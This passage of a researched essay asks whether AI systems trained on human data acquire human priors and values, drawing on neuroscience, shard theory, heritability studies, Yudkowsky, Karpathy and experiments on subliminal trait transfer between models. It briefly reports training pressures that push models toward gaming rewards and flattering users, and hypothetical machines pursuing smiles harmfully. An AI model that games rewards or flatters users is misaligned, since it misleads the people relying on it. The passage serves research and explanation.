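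The evidence from neuroscience fits Byrnes's proposal, but it also fits other explanations. Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if these regions held many specialised instructions for learning, but they also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which might require many cell types anyway. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of neuron that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, and these neurons send signals to separate compartments of a learning centre. So a brain can contain many training signals, though a fly's signals need not resemble those behind human shame.

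Songbirds provide closer evidence, because their rewards depend on something they have learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond according to whether each note comes closer to the memorised song than expected. These error signals weaken when the bird sings to a potential mate. The urge to copy is inborn, but the standard for judging its song comes from the older bird. Marblestone admits that the details of Byrnes's theory are far from validated and that testing them would probably require large brain-mapping projects.

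### Crude detectors and bodily signals

Imprinting is the simplest known case of a crude inborn detector training a more precise learned one. A chick can become attached to a red box, which shows that this training works only when the crude cue occurs together with its usual cause, the mother hen.

Sexual aversion between siblings may develop in a similar way. Genes cannot encode what a particular brother looks like, but they could reduce later attraction to anyone who was constantly present in early childhood. If this hypothesis, proposed by the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck in 1891, is right, unrelated children who grow up together should also develop the aversion, while siblings who grow up apart should not. On Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children lived together in groups, few married within their group. But when Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed people who had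 grown up this way, many remembered feeling attracted to their peers. Social pressure may therefore explain the rarity of these marriages as much as an inborn aversion does.

Turner accepts that detectors like these exist, but points out that they respond to sights, sounds and smells, so they are not examples of genes locating an abstract concept. The dispute is partly about what counts as direct, but it becomes a real disagreement over values such as fairness, which have no obvious sensory cue. Turner asks what crude signal could indicate being cheated reliably enough to explain why people everywhere want to punish cheats. Anger at someone who takes food out of one's hand might be a starting point, but nobody has traced how it would develop into resentment of tax evasion.

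Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, thinks Turner looks for the connection in the wrong place. Organisms sought food and avoided danger long before any of them had a cortex, and some do so without neurons. When the cortex evolved, the body already had systems for regulating hunger, fear and sexual arousal. Genes therefore didn't have to locate a concept of food in the cortex. Signals about the body's state only had to reach the cortex, which could then learn what affects them.

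Kulveit relies on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own inputs and acts to make some of its predictions come true. Genes fix a few of these predictions, such as "I am not hungry". When the body's state doesn't match one, the person acts to restore the match, and their knowledge of kitchens and shops becomes connected to hunger because it helps them do so. Fear works similarly. Seeing a stranger with a knife changes a person's heart rate and hormones. A brain that has learned to predict those changes already links the concept of an armed stranger to fear, without needing a separate circuit to connect them. On this account, a drive is a prior about one's own body that, unlike ordinary priors, does not change with experience.

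Turner has conceded that his argument should have said more about these older systems. But he wants evidence that they reach abstract concepts, and he doesn't see how bodily signals would make love for one's family easier to specify. Kulveit's account is most convincing for hunger, pain and fear, which involve obvious changes in the body. It is harder to apply to honesty, since a comfortable lie may cause no bodily change until the liar has learned to feel guilty.

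### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, went on to ask what values would look like if genes supplied only simple rewards. Their answer, shard theory, is that a person's values are many separate influences on decisions, called shards, each active in certain situations. The podcast AXRP (2023) describes the theory as a perspective on alignment that focuses on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common. David Udell's *Shard Theory* applies it to any system that learns by reinforcement, human or artificial.

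*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person who tells a joke and sees a friend smile. The smile activates the person's inborn reward circuits, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that came just before the reward, such as the decision to visit the friend or to tell the joke. After many such episodes, those thoughts arise more readily whenever the friend is relevant, and the person has acquired a friendship shard.

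A decision can activate several shards at once. Suppose a woman must choose between working late and having dinner with the friend. Her friendship shard favours plans that include the dinner, while other shards, which grew out of praise or fear of losing her job, favour staying at work. Pope and Turner compare this to bidding. A shard tends to favour plans that her model of the world represents as the kind that led to reward in the past.

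Shard theory distinguishes the rewards that train a person from what the person wants. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them intense pleasure but killed someone they loved, which would be puzzling if people simply sought reward. According to the theory, past rewards have made them care about the loved one, and that concern now counts against pressing the button, however much reward would follow.

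Shard theory and Byrnes's account are largely compatible. Byrnes says more about the inborn signals and how learned concepts come to trigger them, while Pope and Turner say more about the values that result. Neither account has an agreed formula for the strength of a value or for how competing values combine. This makes shard theory hard to test, because one can explain almost any choice afterwards by supposing that the shard favouring it was stronger.

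### Does heritability show that genes code for values?

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objects that shard theory comes close to treating the mind as a blank slate. He argues that many differences in political, religious and moral values are moderately heritable, so genes must contribute more than a few crude rewards. He cites a 2015 analysis by Tinca Polderman and colleagues that combined twin studies of 17,804 traits, with data from more than 14 million twin pairs. The average heritability was 0.49, and shared upbringing usually had little effect. In another analysis, of 134 studies, the heritability of the main personality traits was about 0.4.

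Miller points out that heritability often rises with age, as with intelligence, where it goes from about 0.2 in infancy to 0.8 in adulthood. He thinks shard theory implies the opposite, because experience should matter more as it accumulates. He also rejects Turner's starting assumption that the cortex is mostly random at birth, citing studies in which genetic differences affected the connections between regions throughout the cortex.

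These findings rule out the idea that parents and teachers can instil whatever values they choose. They do not show that genes code for the values themselves, because heritability estimates also include indirect genetic influence. For example, in 2012 Miller and his colleagues published a twin study of how much people talk and text on mobile phones. They found that phone use was heritable, but phones are far too recent for natural selection to have produced a circuit for texting. Genes must affect phone use through something else, such as sociability.

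Genes can influence what people learn through many indirect routes. Turner expects mathematical ability to be heritable because genes affect how well certain brain regions learn, not because they contain any mathematics. A reader's comment on *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* describes a route that needs no difference in the brain. Someone whose genes make them small and weak has more reason to learn to fear aggressive people, who pose a greater danger to them. Their anxiety would appear partly genetic in a twin study, although they learned it from experience.

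In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes accepts both that personality is substantially predictable from genes and that people learn their goals and preferences within their lifetimes. These are compatible because the most important rewards arise inside the person's own head. Parents can praise a child for playing the violin, but they cannot decide how rewarding the child finds praise or music. This could also explain why heritability rises with age. As people grow up, they choose more of their own friends, work and hobbies, based partly on what they find rewarding. Miller's point about traits that first appear at puberty has a similar answer, since Pope attributes later sexual desires mostly to changes in the reward circuits as a person matures.

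Miller also argues that if genes had to "scan" a finished mind to shape it, they could not build a heart or a spine either. This misses Turner's point. A heart has much the same structure in everybody, and genes can guide its growth through predictable signals between cells, but the concept of a scientist depends on what a particular person happens to learn. Miller's evidence about the cortex does more to weaken the claim that its wiring starts out random, but Turner has said that his argument could hold without that claim, as long as learned concepts still form in unpredictable places.

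A gene that affected how people thought about power, and had no other detectable effect, would be much better evidence for direct coding. Such a gene is unlikely, because Miller himself says that thousands of genetic variants affect each trait and that each variant affects many traits. We would expect this pattern if genes acted through indirect routes, but it is weak evidence that they do, because height shows the same pattern and genes certainly build the skeleton.

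### How a learning bias shapes a moral rule

Genes or earlier experience can also affect values by changing which rule a person infers from the same examples. Suppose a boy sees other children scolded for putting muddy boots on a bench. He could infer a rule about acts, that nobody may put muddy boots there, or a rule about outcomes, that nobody may let muddy boots stay there. Both rules forbid everything he has seen punished, but only the second requires him to remove boots that somebody else has left.

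Shaun Nichols and colleagues found in 2016 that people strongly favour act rules, which forbid causing an outcome, over outcome rules, which also forbid allowing it. Participants inferred that an unfamiliar rule was an act rule after a single example of somebody breaking it by deliberately causing an outcome. The researchers explain this preference partly by the same principle as in the number game, where a narrower hypothesis gains support if all the examples fall within it. If the outcome rule covers twice as many possible violations as the act rule, and examples are drawn at random from the violations, each example of an act doubles the odds in favour of the act rule, so five examples multiply the odds by 32.

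A single example only doubles the odds that a rule is about acts, so people who are confident after one example must already have expected rules to be about acts. In 2017, Alisabeth Ayars and Nichols tested whether experience could produce such an expectation. Participants who had first learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to interpret a new rule in the same way than those who had learned three rules about acts. Ayars and Nichols call the expectation an overhypothesis, Goodman's term for a general belief about what kind of rule to expect. Most rules that children meet are about acts, so children could learn to expect such rules without being born with that expectation.

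The experiment shows that experience can change the bias in adults, but an inborn preference might still give children a starting point. Even a fully learned bias requires the learner to distinguish what an agent does from what merely happens, and sensitivity to agents appears early in infancy. The difference between the two kinds of rule can also have large consequences. Someone who has learned not to lie and someone who has learned to minimise lies will agree in most conversations, but not when one lie would prevent five.

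### Mammalian values, cognition and history

All these accounts leave open how much of what people call their values is inherited. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) proposes a rough division of human values into values shared with other mammals, the effects of human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history.

The mammalian part of this account draws on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who described seven emotional systems with roots below the cortex: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Seeking drives exploration and supports the others. Care makes looking after the young rewarding, and panic or grief makes separation painful, which encourages animals to stay together. A funeral might combine grief, which other mammals also seem to feel, with an understanding that death is permanent and the customs of a particular religion.

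On this view, many apparent conflicts between cultures may be conflicts over how to satisfy the same underlying values. Sarma and Hay imagine two friends who disagree about whether to eat Indian or Italian food. If one really wants spice and the other noodles, a Thai restaurant will satisfy both. But shared motives can also produce conflict that no compromise removes, as when two parents who care equally about their own children want the same place at a school.

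A system that learns what people value by watching them needs some initial assumptions. Sarma and Hay argue that a prior based on mammalian motives would let it learn from fewer examples and make fewer dangerous mistakes. Without that prior, a household robot might recognise that the family dog is nutritious but not that the family loves it. The system could learn cultural details, such as how to prepare a meal, later from books, films and observation, just as children learn customs without living through the history that produced them.

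Sarma and Hay call their division informal, and its biological part is disputed. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, for example, denies that emotions such as fear have dedicated circuits. Even if Panksepp was right, his seven systems would not fully determine moral values. An animal can care for its own offspring and be indifferent to strangers, and many mammals kill the young of others. Concern for all people, or for animals, would have to come mostly from cognition and culture.

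### What would an artificial learner have to share?

The accounts overlap, and different accounts could be true of different values. But they imply different requirements for an artificial system meant to acquire human values the way people do.

| Account | What the artificial learner would have to share |
|---|---|
| Genes code directly for many values (the view that Turner rejects) | A large set of specific dispositions, including some that appear only at certain ages |
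| Byrnes's learning and steering parts | Many human-like training signals, and circuits that learn to connect them to new concepts |
| Crude detectors | The same simple cues, and surroundings in which those cues usually have the same causes as in human childhood |
| Kulveit's bodily signals | A body, or a substitute for one, with internal states that the system acts to keep within limits |
| Shard theory | Similar rewards for similar experiences, and a learning process that strengthens the thoughts leading up to a reward |
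| Nichols's moral rule learning | A distinction between acts and outcomes, and an expectation, inborn or learned, that rules are about acts |
| Sarma and Hay's mammalian values | Motives like those of other mammals, and access to human culture, but not necessarily human cognition |

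## Why might training on human data fail to pass on human priors?

Developers do not give a language model a body, a childhood or a hypothalamus. They give it text, images and video, most of which came from people who had all of these. Several researchers doubt that such records can pass on the priors of the people who made them. Their reasoning rests on three premises:

1. Innate machinery acting on experience produces human behaviour.
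2. Records of behaviour contain the products of that machinery but not the machinery itself.
3. A different kind of learner can reproduce the products by other means.

If all three premises are true, a network could match the records without acquiring human priors, and could then differ from people in cases the records don't cover. The premises don't establish whether training would produce such a network, because that depends on which ways of matching the records training tends to find.

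### Kind parents and detached levers

In his 2008 essay *Detached Lever Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued that upbringing needs innate machinery to work on. The title comes from a science-fiction story in which a captain boards an alien ship that can pass through asteroids, pries a lever off its bridge and fits it to his own ship, expecting his ship to do the same. Yudkowsky thinks people make this mistake about words and upbringing because these are visible and vary, while the machinery they depend on is hidden and constant. We hear the word "apple" only sometimes, but the brain's ability to recognise apples is always there, so we overlook it.

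Yudkowsky applied this to the proposal that an AI would become kind if it had kind parents. An animal that grows a thick coat in cold weather needs everything that a permanently furry animal needs, plus a way to sense the cold and grow hair in response. Somebody who saw only the cold and then the fur might think the cold alone produced it. Similarly, a child who returns kindness for kindness has inherited a complicated conditional response, and the parents' kindness only triggers it. His other example is creole languages. Children who grow up hearing a mixture of rudimentary languages come to speak one with a full grammar, so they are not simply copying what they hear.

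Byrnes's account of the brain's learning and steering parts implies that values need inborn training signals, and he makes the same objection to raising an AI in a loving family. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth with affection and firm boundaries, and some of these attempts ended in terrible injuries. In a gentler experiment that began in 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised an infant chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son for nine months. She learned to respond to many spoken phrases but not to speak.

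Byrnes accepts that upbringing matters, since people from different cultures have systematically different ideas of a good life, and neglect in Romanian orphanages greatly harmed children. He suspects that raising an AI in a loving family would probably work if developers had first built in human social instincts. Without those instincts, he expects a good childhood to achieve little, especially in a system that keeps learning after release. Adults who move to a distant city often drop their parents' habits for others that suit them better, and what suits an AI would depend on its innate dispositions.

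All this supports the claim that human behaviour depends on innate machinery, but Yudkowsky's broader prediction has held up less well. He wrote when many AI programs consisted of hand-written facts such as "apple is a fruit", and he pictured programmers writing each emotional response line by line. He expected a machine given only the levers to do nothing. Language models start without a human brain's inherited structure, yet they have learned grammar from text, and they respond differently to a polite request and an insult although nobody wrote those responses. A general learning procedure can evidently build some of the machinery. This removes one reason to think human data is useless without human genes, but it also shows that very different learners can produce similar behaviour.

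### What a record reveals about the people who made it

A photograph labelled "smile" doesn't include the labeller's reasons. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky examined this problem in a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard wanted to train simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional value. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions better than people do and would hardly confuse a molecule-sized drawing with a person.

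Yudkowsky's answer is that being able to tell two things apart doesn't determine whether to group them. Suppose a machine is trained on three smiles labelled positive and eight pictures of frowns, cats, a boat and a car labelled negative. It is then shown a fourth human smile and two molecular smiley faces. It can easily tell the human face from the molecular ones, but a concept that includes all three fits the training labels as well as one that includes only the human face. People reject the molecular faces because they know what they want the machine to do. If they were sorting paintings instead, they would count the paint that makes up the Mona Lisa's face as a smile.

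He also calculated that there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts for black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, since there are 2^65,536 such images and a concept assigns yes or no to each. That is far too many for labels alone to narrow down to one.

The example exaggerates the problem for current systems, because pretraining supplies far more than eleven labelled pictures. People write about why they value smiles, when a smile is false and what would be horrible about a forced one. Large records also include many cases where different priors lead to different answers, as 53 did for Anna and Ben in the number game. Court rulings, philosophers' thought experiments and arguments about fiction include such cases for moral judgement. The records can therefore rule out many hypotheses about the machinery, even though they don't contain it.

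Human data cannot rule out every way of generalising that differs from ours. People seldom state what nobody around them would dispute, so the most widely shared priors may receive the least explicit discussion. Some considerations also have no effect on behaviour until a new situation arises. Yudkowsky gives the case of Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose husband and parents fought for years over whether to remove her feeding tube. He argues that pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece could not teach a machine how to judge such a case, because nobody there survived in that condition and the relevant considerations never influenced who counted as alive.

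That may be too strong, since a learner that had inferred the Greeks' reasons for valuing life could extrapolate from them. The Schiavo case also shows that shared priors don't guarantee agreement, because her husband and parents belonged to the same species and culture but reached opposite conclusions. It would be unreasonable to require an artificial learner to give the human answer where people disagree. A fairer test is whether its answers fall within the range of human answers and depend on the same considerations.

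Yudkowsky's last objection is that a machine that valued smiles might wire people's faces into permanent ones even if it had exactly the human concept of a smile. Human priors about what counts as a smile would not prevent this, because the mistake is choosing smiles as the goal.

### Animals and ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, has a different reason for expecting language models to be unlike people. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that developers are building "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals (excerpted in Willison, 2025, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). Evolution produced animal brains, whereas developers train models to imitate people using data people have put on the internet.

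Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, attributes the differences between animal minds and language models to the pressures that shaped them. Animals must keep a body alive in a dangerous world. Natural selection gave them drives for power, status and reproduction, along with fear, anger and disgust, and living in groups made them devote much of their brains to dealing with allies and enemies. Language models get most of their training signal from imitating text. Developers then reward them for solving set problems, which encourages them to guess what a task rewards. Developers also choose between versions partly by how many users return, which encourages flattery. An animal that fails at almost any important task may die, so selection favours broad competence. Karpathy thinks models' abilities are uneven partly because they don't face this pressure when they fail at a task such as counting the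 letters in a word.

The list contains hypotheses about causes, not measurements of how models generalise. Different pressures can also produce similar results, as with the wings of birds and bats. Karpathy himself describes language models as still rooted in animal intelligence because they are trained on so much human-made material, and he thinks developers could and should make them more like animals over time.

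In the same interview he called pretraining "our crappy evolution". A newborn zebra can run within minutes because evolution has equipped it to, so it doesn't have to learn by trial and error how to move each muscle. By comparing pretraining to evolution, he concedes that a pretrained network doesn't begin its later training as a blank slate either.

Patel doubted that evolution and pretraining provide the same kind of starting point. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Patel pointed out that evolution has to fit everything into about 3 gigabytes of DNA, so it must pass on a way of finding knowledge more than knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that the compression was remarkable and that DNA includes learning algorithms, but answered that developers want useful systems and know how to build ghosts. Patel's point matters because the best-supported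 human priors are drives and biases in attention and learning, which are the kind of thing that fits into a genome. Pretraining gives a network a vast amount of knowledge and some habits of learning, but no obvious counterpart to hunger or pain.

### Is evolution the wrong comparison?

Pope (2022), in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, argues that we should predict how an AI's training will turn out by comparing it with what a person learns in a lifetime, not with evolution. He was answering a well-known pessimistic argument that an AI might end up wanting something other than what its training rewarded, because evolution had a similar result. Natural selection favoured humans who spread their genes, but humans ended up wanting other things, such as sex with contraception.

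Pope argues that gradient descent changes a network's own connections, much as learning changes a brain's. Evolution instead changes genes, which specify a learning process and reward circuits, and only then does learning shape a person's thoughts. A genome also has far fewer adjustable parts than a brain or a large network. Pope also points out that the human species evolved once, in surroundings that nobody can now observe in detail, while billions of people learn values in ways that researchers can study. He adds that evolution could not have made our ancestors value genetic fitness itself. None of them had the concept, so there were no differences in how much they valued it for selection to act on.

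These are good reasons to be careful with the pessimistic argument. They also limit what Karpathy's contrast can show, because once we know a person's reward circuits, learning process and surroundings, we learn nothing more about their values from how the circuits evolved. An artificial learner with the same circuits wouldn't need the evolutionary history. But Pope's reasoning doesn't show that a network can do without the circuits. When a commenter asked him about a snake of human intelligence that grew up in human society, Pope replied that it would probably come to value very different things because it would lack human-like reward circuitry. Yudkowsky agrees that this circuitry matters to what a learner comes to value.

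Scott Viteri, in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, more directly denies that many different means could produce the same competence. He argues that a capable AI's training data and procedure will matter more than its architecture, because relatively few kinds of mind work well. For example, image classifiers that are accurate enough tend to develop the same internal features, such as curve detectors. Viteri extends this argument to values. If octopuses had invented modern AI, they would first have had to build computers, factories and a global economy. He expects that they would have acquired reasonably human values through the enormous amount of cooperation this requires.

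The argument is stronger for concepts than for values. Viteri admits that even large models fresh from pretraining are "pretty alien", and that he hasn't yet shown that large-scale cooperation requires human values. A civilisation devoted to making paperclips might also cooperate very well. He also expects an AI to become dangerous before the pressure towards good values has had much effect. His argument justifies looking for convergence in trained networks, but not assuming it.

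### A trait hidden in numbers

Experiments on subliminal learning come closer to testing whether a learner's starting point affects what it picks up from another's output. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. They ask it to continue sequences of random-looking numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
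3. They fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining numbers. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. Here the student also picks up the teacher's tendency to name cats, even though the outputs it learns from have nothing to do with cats. Cloud and colleagues found that the tendency did not transfer when teacher and student came from different base models.

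Their explanation depends on shared starting weights, and the two-weight network from earlier can illustrate it. The network multiplies its inputs by a and b and adds the results. Teacher and student both start at a = b = 1. The teacher then acquires a trait that changes a to 2, so for the inputs 1 and 0 it outputs 2 instead of 1. The student trains only on the inputs 1 and 1, for which the teacher outputs 3 and the student 2. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5 moves the student to a = b = 1.5, which matches the teacher on the training example. For the inputs 1 and 0, the student's output has also risen from 1 to 1.5, halfway to the teacher's, so it has picked up part of a trait it was never shown. A student that started at a = 0 and b = 3 would already output 3 on the training example, so it would learn nothing and would still output 0 for the inputs 1 and 0.

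The first result is an instance of a general rule. If a small change Δ in the shared weights separates the teacher from the student, then the student's first step s satisfies, to a close approximation,

s · Δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

where η is the learning rate and JΔ is the effect of the change on the outputs for the training inputs. In the example both sides equal 0.5. Because a square cannot be negative, the first step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. The rule gives no such assurance to a student with different starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) puts the idea less formally: the student can trace a pattern in the numbers back to a bias only if it has the same internal structures linking the two.

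Later experiments support the importance of a shared starting point but show that it is a matter of degree. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned small student models on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal. They trained many students with different settings and counted how many came to favour the animal more than every comparison student did. The comparison students were trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

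| Teacher and student | Students that beat every comparison student | Median rise among them in the probability of naming the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
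| Pythia and OLMo, which differ in architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance alone would not explain even the weakest of these effects. But when Tang and colleagues let students learn from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next word, teacher-student pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. In larger models, most results show no transfer between model families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports none between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. A Qwen student of an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats named cats 1.2% of the time, down from 2.0% before training. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student from the teacher's own base model became better at counting letters after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. A Nemotron student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

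The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues transferred a preference for wolves to a Qwen model, which then named wolves in about half of its answers. When they replaced the standard opening instruction with one that called the model ChatGPT, the figure fell to about 20%. They concluded that the whole effect was an artefact of LoRA, which trains a small addition to a model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. With about 25,800 sequences, their students named cats 87% of the time after training with the smallest LoRA addition and 3% after training all their weights. But penalties that held a student near its starting point also strengthened the transfer, as did more data. Tang and colleagues obtained some transfer without LoRA.

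A human teacher and a network student share neither starting weights nor architecture. If hidden traits pass easily only between closely related learners, a network is unlikely to absorb human priors through subtle statistical traces in text about other subjects. It would have to learn them from what people openly say and do.

However, the comparison fails in several ways. Researchers remove every visible sign of the trait from the numbers, but nobody removes human preferences from pretraining data, which is full of them. A closer parallel is an experiment by Andrew Draganov and colleagues, described by Feng and colleagues. The teacher model preferred something such as the United Kingdom and answered ordinary requests, and the researchers filtered out answers that mentioned it. The preference still passed to students, even those from other model families, apparently because the text contained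 faint clues that human readers could often spot. The meaning of text can therefore carry a preference between model families, which hidden statistical patterns rarely do. The number experiments also transfer only one small quirk between models that already share nearly everything else, and a fondness for cats is not a prior about how to generalise. These experiments are good evidence that different learners can learn different things from the same data, but weak evidence about whether human priors can pass to a network.

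### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

So far the argument has assumed that a network can at least match human behaviour. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that learning to match it from data is intractable, meaning the time required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could do it.

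Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, gives the formal statement. An engineer can draw samples from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation s and what a person did in it. The task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of those that would be human-like in situation s, and n is the size of the situation's description. If 5 out of 100 possible responses would be human-like, guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and the program has to beat that by a margin ε. The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The method may also fail on many attempts. The theorem therefore covers fairly poor imitations of people as well as perfect ones.

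The proof uses an existing problem about strings of bits with yes-or-no labels. It is guaranteed that either a short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to find out which. Computer scientists had already proved that this is hard. Suppose the engineer had a fast method that worked for any distribution. The engineer could run it on the labelled strings and test the resulting program on new ones. If that program beat chance, there must be a short program that predicts every label. The fast method would therefore solve the hard problem quickly, so no such method can exist unless many other problems believed to be hard are also easy.

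Guerzhoy objects that the proof concerns a method that works for any distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw samples, whereas human behaviour is one distribution with a great deal of structure. People playing chess, for instance, nearly always make legal moves. The same proof would show that no system could learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although networks have done this since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. Some distributions are unlearnable, such as the outputs of a good cryptographic function, but nobody has shown that human behaviour resembles them. If a person encrypts a message by hand with a secret random key, no learner could predict the result, but neither could other people.

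A worst-case result shows that no method succeeds quickly on every problem of a certain kind, but individual problems of that kind may still be easy. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, states the theorem as follows: learning a model of human cognition is hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Priors are such assumptions. In this respect the theorem resembles the no-free-lunch theorem, and it doesn't settle whether some learner's priors suit human behaviour well enough to make it learnable. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that any do.

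If the theorem did apply to human behaviour, it would undermine the claim that a different learner can reproduce that behaviour by other means, and nobody would need to worry about networks that match people for the wrong reasons. If it doesn't apply, a learner could succeed with priors that suit human data, even if they aren't human priors. For example, the way a convolutional network processes patterns suits photographs whether or not the network shares any other human way of seeing.

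## Which human-like priors do trained networks acquire?

Researchers have not settled by argument whether networks can pick up human priors from human data, so they have tried to measure trained networks' priors. To do this, they need cases where different priors lead to different answers, as with Anna and Ben.

### How to measure a network's prior

One way to study a learner's prior is to give it examples that fit two rules equally well, then test it on a case where the rules give different answers. Its choice then reveals its prior. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to three models that accept both pictures and text. In one test, a green cube is a "dax" and a yellow sphere is a "fep", and the model has to name a yellow cube. It will answer "dax" if it goes by shape and "fep" if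 it goes by colour.

Another method, iterated learning, feeds a learner's answers back to it as new examples. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used it on the language model GPT-4. To find out what the model expected about men's lifespans, they went through these steps:

1. They told the model a man's current age and asked it to predict how long he would live.
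2. They picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan.
3. They gave the model the new age, asked again, and repeated the cycle.

After a few rounds the starting age no longer matters, and the answers follow the model's prior. To see why, suppose a learner holds each hypothesis h with its prior probability P(h). Data d generated from those hypotheses then appear with probability P(d). If the learner draws its next hypothesis h′ from the posterior, the probability of h′ is

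Σ P(h′ | d) × P(d) = P(h′)

where the sum runs over all possible data. The prior therefore reproduces itself, and in ordinary cases every other starting point moves towards it. For example, suppose a learner gives rule A a prior probability of 80% and rule B 20%. Rule A produces a red light 75% of the time and a green one otherwise, while rule B produces a red light only 25% of the time. If many chains all start from rule B, 66% of them will have switched to A after one round, 78% will hold A after two, and about 80% after three.

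This method works only if the learner draws its answers at random from the posterior. In the example, A is the more probable rule after either light, so a learner that always chose the more probable rule would pick A every time, and its prior for A would appear to be 100%. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines this problem in language models, which may answer deterministically.

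Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds with GPT-4 for each question. Its estimates of how often a coin lands heads drifted towards never or always, as people's estimates do. Its expectations about causes also looked like human ones, but the researchers compared them by eye because the human results were available only as published graphs. They then used the recovered prior to predict GPT-4's other judgements about causes. For causes that produce an effect, the predictions correlated with the judgements at 0.86, barely better than the 0.85 for a prior that treats all causal strengths as equally likely. For causes that prevent an effect, the figures were 0.79 and 0.72. The resemblance suggests that GPT-4 has acquired human-like priors, but it could have read the facts behind some of them, such as those about lifespans and the length of films.

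Iterated learning began as a model of how languages change when each generation learns from the last. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which Fausto Carcassi, Shane Steinert-Threlkeld and Jakub Szymanik had small networks teach one another quantifiers, words such as "most", over 300 generations. The networks had a bias towards monotone quantifiers. "At least three" is monotone because further cases can never make it false, whereas "an even number of" is not, because one more case can. The quantifiers were random at first, and passing them from one generation to the next magnified the networks' bias. If human languages developed in a similar way, their structure partly reflects how people learn, and a network trained on text might pick this up.

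### Shape, texture and colour

The best-known comparison of human and artificial priors concerns vision. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed them to people and to four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet photographs. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used network, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks.

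Texture was largely sufficient to identify the objects in the training photographs, although shape would also have identified them. Even a modified network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five predictions for 70% of ImageNet photographs. The researchers then repainted every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the object. The patch network's score fell to 10% on these pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them classified by shape in 81% of cases where shape and texture conflicted, so the same architecture can learn to favour either texture or shape, depending on the training pictures.

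Later researchers found several faults in the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that the conflicting texture fills the background as well as the object, which pushes networks' answers towards texture. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have pushed their answers towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted pictures did.

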